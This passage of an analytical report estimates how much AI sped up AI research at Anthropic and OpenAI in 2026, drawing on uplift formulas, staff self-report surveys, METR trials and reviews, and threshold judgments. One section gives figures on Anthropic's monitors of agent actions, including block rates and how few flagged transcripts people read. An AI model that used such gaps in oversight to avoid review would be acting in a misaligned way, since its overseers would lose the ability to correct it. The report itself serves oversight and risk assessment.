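Anthropic could narrow this range with fairly little effort. It could take samples of code from 2024 and 2026, have a model delete every line that the programs don't need, and compare how much is left. It could also check how much of the new code is still in use a few months later.

### From uplift to overall acceleration

Faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion from Greenblatt that research speed is roughly

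(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling while Kwa put researcher uplift above 2. Kwa did not find the difference reassuring, because an uplift of 3.5 would require AI to do more than 90 percent of coding, and Anthropic would therefore reach its threshold only very late in the automation of its engineering.

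METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In November, Cotra worked backward from this result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI was the cause. She reasoned that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If researchers' labor and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, the researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of that number.

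Both calculations fit one formula:

*A* = *s* × *U*^*a* + (1 − *s*)

*A* is overall acceleration, *U* is researcher uplift, *a* is the exponent on labor, and *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. The rest, 1 − *s*, comes from more computing power and continues at its old pace. The table gives the uplift needed to double overall progress.

| Share of normal progress from algorithms | Required pace of algorithmic improvement | Uplift needed, exponent 0.55 | Uplift needed, exponent 0.5 |
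|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 times | 3.5 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Half | 3 times | 7.4 | 9 |
| Two fifths | 3.5 times | 9.8 | 12.3 |

Kwa's 3.5 is in the top row because he compares research speed directly with Anthropic's threshold. Cotra's estimates range from 4 in the top row to 9 in the third. The choice of exponent changes the result modestly, but the share of progress that comes from algorithms can nearly triple it. Anthropic's threshold is about the combined capabilities of its models, and extra chips add to those, so Cotra's extra step is correct and 3.5 is probably too low.

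The same step lowers the estimate of overall acceleration from the code count. An eightfold rise in code, converted to an uplift of 2.83, means that algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, overall progress is then only 1.4 times as fast.

Greenblatt's assumptions have varied. In the earlier essay, he assumed that algorithms account for two fifths of AI progress and that a shortage of chips would remove a quarter of the gain from faster labor. Under those assumptions, a threefold uplift in labor makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast. Replacing the chip assumption with the exponent of 0.55 lowers that to 1.3 times.

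Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps 10, a figure she calls very uncertain, because good ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses these up sooner. Before AI helped much, a growing staff and more chips made up for the increasing difficulty. The staff is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at double speed.

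This effect also complicates one of Kwa's warnings. He calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years and uplift reached 3.5, research would be 5.1 times as fast, since 8^0.45 is about 2.5 and AI would double that. A company would be putting 5.1 times as much effective effort into research, but progress would speed up by less because some of the extra effort would go into offsetting the greater difficulty of new ideas, as it always has.

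Kwa's figure of 2.5 is for spring 2026 and Cotra's 10 is for that autumn, so newer models may explain some of the gap. More code alone is unlikely to explain the rest. If half of research time is spent on coding, an uplift of 9 would require 81 times as much useful code. A 20-fold increase would be enough if everything else also sped up fourfold, so if Cotra is right, AI must be helping a great deal with planning, analysis and other work outside coding. A developer can check this by comparing the uplift in its records with how fast its models are improving. If they are improving twice as fast but the records show an uplift of only 3, either something other than AI is contributing or the records miss much of what AI does.

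### Anthropic's measures of automation

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the narrowest types of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge rated the level of automation. Epoch AI's scale, which the judge used, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).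 At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

The judge found no work at AL5. AI led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That rise is more informative than the August level, provided the company used the same method both times.

AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26 percent of researchers' work completely and the other 74 percent took as long as before, researchers would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be much higher, because AI collaborated on most of the remaining work and may have sped that up too. AI's share can also rise without saving researchers any time, if AI does tasks that nobody would have done before. Claude both investigated and graded the tasks, so any tendency to overrate AI's contribution would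 affect the whole index. Outside engineers could test for this by grading a sample of the tasks.

The oversight measures matter here because a company can speed up research by checking less of it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another monitor reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed. Because only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, Anthropic also relies heavily on AI to rank them correctly.

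The company recorded how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from July 13 to July 20. That week may not be typical, and safety research usually needs fewer chips than training frontier models, so a small share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean little effort. Outsiders could check this measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But chip use shows only what goes into research. If a company's algorithms suddenly began improving twice as fast, it might still use its chips in much the same way.

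### OpenAI's measures of agent work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, reports how heavily the company's researchers use AI. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

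This measure counts the time agents spend working, whatever they produce. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported it as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work, which makes it easy to mistake for a measure of results. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a breakthrough. An agent may also do in one hour what takes a person a week, so the figure could be too low as easily as too high.

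The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. These figures count everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Heavy use suggests that staff find the agents useful, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if they paid for the agents themselves.

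Two other measures track research more directly. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot in that time, so agents may explain only part of the increase. The company also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but for tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention, which a simple success rate would not show. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably excluded much of the most open-ended research.

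OpenAI also found some evidence of time saved. Fewer researchers were posting in a main channel for technical help, and one support team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This shows that agents removed one delay, but not how much that delay had been holding up new models. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

### Chips and research judgment

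As AI takes over more tasks, progress depends increasingly on whatever AI can't speed up. The formulas above treat computing power as one such limit, and OpenAI's records give some idea of how tight it is. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra for safety reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them.

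Greenblatt expects the shortage to worsen as uplift grows, so that each further doubling of researchers' speed adds less than the one before. With a fixed exponent of 0.55, though, going from an uplift of 8 to 16 helps as much as going from 1 to 2. If Greenblatt is right, the larger uplifts in the table are still too small.

Research judgment could be the other limit. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. In one project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the starting point and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and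 written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and much of the value of research judgment is in knowing which small-scale results will carry over.

Anthropic has also tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had followed a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the session up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another Claude, which knew how the session ended, compare their answers with the human's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and about five months later Mythos Preview had it 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 51 percent doesn't mean the model equaled human judgment. The improvement between models is more meaningful, though with only 129 cases each percentage is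 uncertain by several points.

A fairer test would give models and expert researchers the same open-ended tasks and let them design experiments and draw conclusions. If the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, programming skill would not determine the outcome, and the testers could compare how much computing power each participant needed to reach a given result.

Such a test would be useful because better judgment partly makes up for a shortage of chips. A researcher who picks better experiments needs to run fewer of them. In Greenblatt's formula, getting twice as much out of the same computing power would make research about 1.37 times as fast, even if nobody worked any faster. A developer that measured only its researchers' speed and its number of chips would miss this gain.

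Even this test would miss part of research judgment, because the testers would choose the problems. Senior researchers decide which problems deserve a large share of the company's chips, and they may wait months to learn whether they were right. OpenAI's records suggest that people still made most of these decisions in the summer of 2026, since high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote. A rise in that share would be a warning sign, because it would mean that AI was starting to take over one of the last parts of research that still moved at human speed.

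## How far can staff be trusted to report their own speedup?

A developer can tell from its records how much code its staff write and how many experiments they run, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI, so companies ask staff to estimate that. The accuracy of these estimates matters because Anthropic has relied on them when judging how close a model was to its threshold for AI research.

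### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known check on such answers is a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each job. When it was, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

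AI increased the programmers' working time by 19 percent. Before they started, they had expected it to cut that time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting a cut of nearly 40 percent.

The trial's measurements came from the programmers' own records of how long they spent on each job, so they could track their time well enough. But they misjudged how long the work would have taken the other way, with or without AI, even though they did about half of their jobs without AI during the same study.

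The measured slowdown is now out of date. It was also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to have lasted, though there were only 16 of them and practice with AI may have improved their judgment.

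### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the original programmers' time by 18 percent, with a range from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. It cut the new programmers' time by 4 percent, with a range from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

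METR has little confidence in these figures because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some turned the study down for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

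A study can miss most of AI's effect if programmers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the whole list takes 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31 percent. If the programmer keeps those three out of the study, it measures a saving of 10 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data, used deliberately generous values to see how much this kind of selection might matter. It got a speedup of 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent in METR's overall estimate.

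AI agents also made it hard to tell how many hours a task had taken, because people would set an agent to work on it and do something else while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable but still concludes that recent models materially speed programmers up.

METR has since tried other methods. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent suggests that AI made the work about 1.5 to 13 times faster, which is a very wide range. The method still depends on a rough estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, but the estimate comes from a model instead of the worker.

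A pilot from November 2026 looks more promising. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody could hold back a task, because everyone had the same one, and nobody had to give up AI. But the pilot only compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. A script's running time is also far easier to improve and measure than most research.

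### What Anthropic's staff have reported

Anthropic has published staff estimates of their own speedup for more than a year. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and felt 50 percent more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Anthropic published later estimates in the system cards for new models.

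| Survey | People asked | Productivity with AI, by their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | fewer than 20 | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 130 | about 4 times |

Anthropic asked different people each time, so the table is not reliable evidence of a trend. The Opus 4.5 survey went to heavy users, and the Mythos figure came from a poll on Slack, the company's internal chat. A single high estimate can also skew the small surveys. If all 16 people gave an estimate for Opus 4.6, the highest estimate, a gain of 700 percent, raised the average from about 115 percent to 152 percent.

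Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers surveyed by Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

The Mythos figure alarmed some readers and struck others as impossible. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calculates what the figure would imply if staff meant researcher uplift, which covers all their work and not only coding. The essay raises labor to the power of 0.55 and assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress. Under those assumptions, fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Believing that staff had fourfold uplift would have cut the author's median estimate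 of the time until AI fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

The author didn't believe it, and guessed with low confidence that the true uplift was about 1.55, which by the same formula would speed up overall progress by about 18 percent. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. He was describing older models and may not have meant exactly the same quantity. Still, he could see the company's own data, and his estimate was much closer to the outside skeptic's than to his staff's.

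Anthropic also stated in its system card that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about 40. Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of about 5.3 is enough to double progress, and 40 would make it more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of research, or it didn't take "four times" to mean uplift in this sense. Staff may have made the much weaker claim that last week's work would have taken four times as long by hand. Redwood Research complained that outsiders couldn't tell which, because Anthropic had not published the question it asked staff. Anthropic added some detail in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7.

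### METR's review of the February survey

The survey of 16 employees mattered far more than the others because it was Anthropic's main evidence, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument with access to the survey's questions and other unpublished material.

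The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could within three months be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which fits someone who thought the chance was 1 percent as well as someone who thought it was 45 percent. Even if every respondent had chosen it, they could all have thought the chance was almost 50 percent, far above "very low".

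The result wasn't unanimous at first, because five of the 16 chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even a gentle follow-up distorts a survey if it goes only to people with alarming answers. Some employees will have misread the question in the other direction, and Anthropic didn't follow up with them.

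Anthropic then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A fair summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and dropped the point from an updated version of the review.

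The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Staff could see from the title and opening line that the survey would help rule ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-up and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answer options and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their work, which its own trials had led it to doubt. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might do with better tools.

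METR's most important objection is that even a perfect survey asking whether AI can fully replace a researcher wouldn't detect the acceleration that comes before that point. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction. Every employee could truthfully answer that the model couldn't replace a researcher, even though the company's progress might be several times faster than before.

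METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. Developers most need a reliable answer about internal models, but these have no record of public use, so a weak staff survey would be much harder to make up for.

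### How honest people get it wrong

Staff can greatly overstate their speedup without meaning to, just because AI changes which tasks they take on. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing the same week's work without AI would take 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can honestly claim to be almost four times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than the work it displaced, AI has not increased the value of the researcher's output. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, 27 percent of the work staff did with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done.

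METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answer for the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a bigger gap between speed and value. It also asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. That number should be higher than the gain in individual output, since a bigger team has to coordinate, but it wasn't clearly higher. Many people had probably given a rough impression instead of working through the question.

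Staff can also mistake ease for speed. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A taxi is faster than walking but also much less tiring, and someone looking back on the day may not separate the two. The evidence for this is weaker than for changing tasks, because a real speedup would also make people reluctant to give up AI.

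Staff don't seem to judge their speedup much better in hindsight. In spring 2026, METR's respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to what the programmers in the 2025 trial believed while METR was measuring a slowdown. The comparison is loose because these were different people doing different work, but the later group apparently remembered feeling faster. As people switch more completely to AI, they also have less recent experience of working without it to correct that impression.

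Programming with AI can also create extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI gathered on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. A programmer who hands over twice as much code feels twice as productive, even though colleagues have to do the extra checking.

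Anthropic has the same bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence than a comparison between different people. By August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Staff who skip most of that reading will report a larger speedup than staff who do it, whether or not the unread output is any good.

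### What staff reports are still good for

Benchmarks, trials and company records also have problems. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one on a model that nobody outside has seen. Redwood Research has doubts about the fourfold figure, but it considers careful surveys of staff and managers one of the best available ways to estimate uplift from unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used employee surveys and about 15 interviews in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, alongside performance data and records of computing power.

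A biased answer can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. People mostly seem to overestimate their own speed, so a low figure is stronger evidence than a high one. If an AI company's staff reported almost no speedup, it would be reasonable to believe them, at least until agents did a lot of research on their own, since research could then speed up without any individual employee going faster. Answers to the February survey's question about replacement probably erred downward, because of the question's wording and the follow-up. The worrying answers to that question therefore deserved the most attention, but Anthropic's follow-up explained them away.

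Staff surveys are more reliable for tracking changes in speedup than for measuring its size. If staff always overestimate their speedup by half, the ratio between two surveys' estimates is still correct. This holds only if the company asks the same people the same question each time, and the surveys will overstate the change if easy, low-value tasks take up a growing share of the week.

Internal consistency is a weaker reason for trust. METR threw out only 3 percent of its responses for contradictions and other flaws, and the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But people can be consistently wrong, and the salary question was hypothetical. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both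 were overstating their gains.

### A better survey

METR's first recommendation is to ask staff about the value of their work. It has asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This is harder to answer than a question about speed, but low-value work, such as building websites nobody needed, doesn't inflate the answer. METR would also ask managers and researchers who study productivity, who may be less attached to their own impressions. For questions about replacing a researcher, it recommends neutral wording and either letting respondents enter any percentage or including an option such as "below 1 percent". It also recommends that companies disclose how long respondents had used the model and direct any follow-up questions to everyone or to a random selection.

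METR wants larger samples of staff, while Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what uplift means and have thought hard about it, even if they aren't typical. Ideally, it would have an outside organization ask them. Redwood Research's preference makes more sense for a number used in a threshold, because a hundred quick answers to an ambiguous question can all be wrong in the same direction. A larger sample is better for finding the few people who have noticed something new, such as a model doing a junior colleague's whole job.

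Whichever staff a company surveys, it needs something to check their answers against to know how far off they are. METR suggests surveying the same people repeatedly. Its median respondent predicted a gain of 2.5 times by March 2027, and what those people report then will at least show whether their expectations were sensible. METR also suggests taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month, so that the question about giving up AI is no longer hypothetical.

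A frontier company may find that too expensive, but it could add a short survey to a fixed-task experiment like METR's pilot. After the task, participants would estimate how much faster the newer model had made them. If they estimated a speedup of 3x and the experiment measured 1.8x, the company could scale down its staff's other reported speedups by roughly the same ratio.

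## Had Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold in 2026, and could outsiders tell?

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge from staff reports, capability scores and records of AI use whether it had crossed its threshold for AI research. One way to cross it is for the company's models to improve twice as fast as before, largely because of AI's help. Until early November, Anthropic held that it had not crossed the threshold. On November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had. METR had just spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, so this is the fullest public case so far of a developer judging its own position, though most of the best evidence is still secret.

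### Anthropic's verdict from April to October

In April, Anthropic judged AI's effect on the company's progress to be "well short of" a doubling. It had just introduced Mythos Preview, which by Anthropic's own figures scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on AECI, the company's capability index. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the same trend, which made it hard to tell whether progress had lastingly accelerated or Mythos Preview was just unusually strong.

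Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Anthropic still held that it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

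In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and recommended that the company report more leading indicators. The August report included some. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that these indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

METR read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator.

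Both versions are accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But 1.2 is also less than 2, so someone who read only the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was close to 2 or well below it. At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's progress is only eleven days short of two years' progress at the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that phrase seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

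The company also had to say what was causing the acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, and that it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the pace high until July.

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and judged the model's effect on research to be "in line with current trends". METR's usual pre-release check produced findings consistent with this. According to METR (2026), such a check involves ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This is enough for METR to see whether a model stands out from the trend, but METR can learn little from it about whether the trend itself is worrying. Anthropic privately estimated that the trend was already nearly twice as steep as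 before.

Later in September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It gave a figure of about 1.7 in the card for one of its smaller Haiku models. Because 1.5 is a minimum, the Opus figure doesn't show whether the company had crossed the threshold.

On October 26, Anthropic filed a draft prospectus warning investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner compared this with the amended version of November 2, in which Anthropic admitted that it had already failed to identify one such acceleration until afterward. Anthropic also said there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be sued for misleading investors,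 so these statements deserve some weight, but fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR published its findings three days later, in an assessment of the acceleration and a separate review of the August risk report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analyzed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model.

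Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that donations fund METR and that Anthropic had invited it.

METR's access was limited because Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without testing the unreleased models for this assessment. METR dated those models by when most employees could start using them. This is better than using the release date, because a company can change how long it holds models back and some models are never released.

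Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That judgment covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. The main public evidence is AECI, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

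METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews offer some support for both AI and other factors as causes. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take up to two days, which made some experiments too much trouble to attempt, and that staff now tested far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

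METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, staff felt that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the uplift of about 10 that she calculated from METR's results. The match adds little evidence, since her figure depends on a very rough model of research and staff tend to overestimate their own speed.

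### How method moves the verdict across the line

Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration are on both sides of 2, or close enough to it that a small change in method would move them across it.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| System card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 |
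| METR's main analysis of AECI, including internal models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR's main estimate is below 2, but this is weak evidence because its interval is so wide. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio was above 2. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the design of the index.

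To put models on one scale, an index has to estimate how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. The larger the estimated difference, the larger the gain for a model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks. The newest models differ mainly on those tasks, so the estimate changes how steep the most recent part of the curve looks. According to Brinsa, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 by varying this estimate, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

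When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second is right, competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 is the better estimate.

The choice of baseline can also change whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. On METR's chart, AECI was recently rising by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If the baseline is instead the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic reported in the spring, the ratio is 2.1. The two baselines might not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic may have recalculated its index since then, but a difference of less than two points a year is enough to move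 the company from below the threshold to above it.

Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. If the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much AI help was 17 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.7.

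An older baseline would have the opposite effect. On Epoch AI's public index, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was enough to more than double the pace of progress. With a slow enough baseline, almost any successful period would seem to cross the threshold, so it makes sense that the threshold also includes a condition about what caused the speedup.

That condition also makes the threshold ambiguous. The policy requires the pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made progress only 1.67 times as fast. On a strict reading, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 to cross the threshold, if AI still supplied 80 percent of the increase. But the policy also requires only that AI plausibly account for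 a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that a total of 2 is enough. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a worked example.

### Why risk could be low with the threshold crossed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

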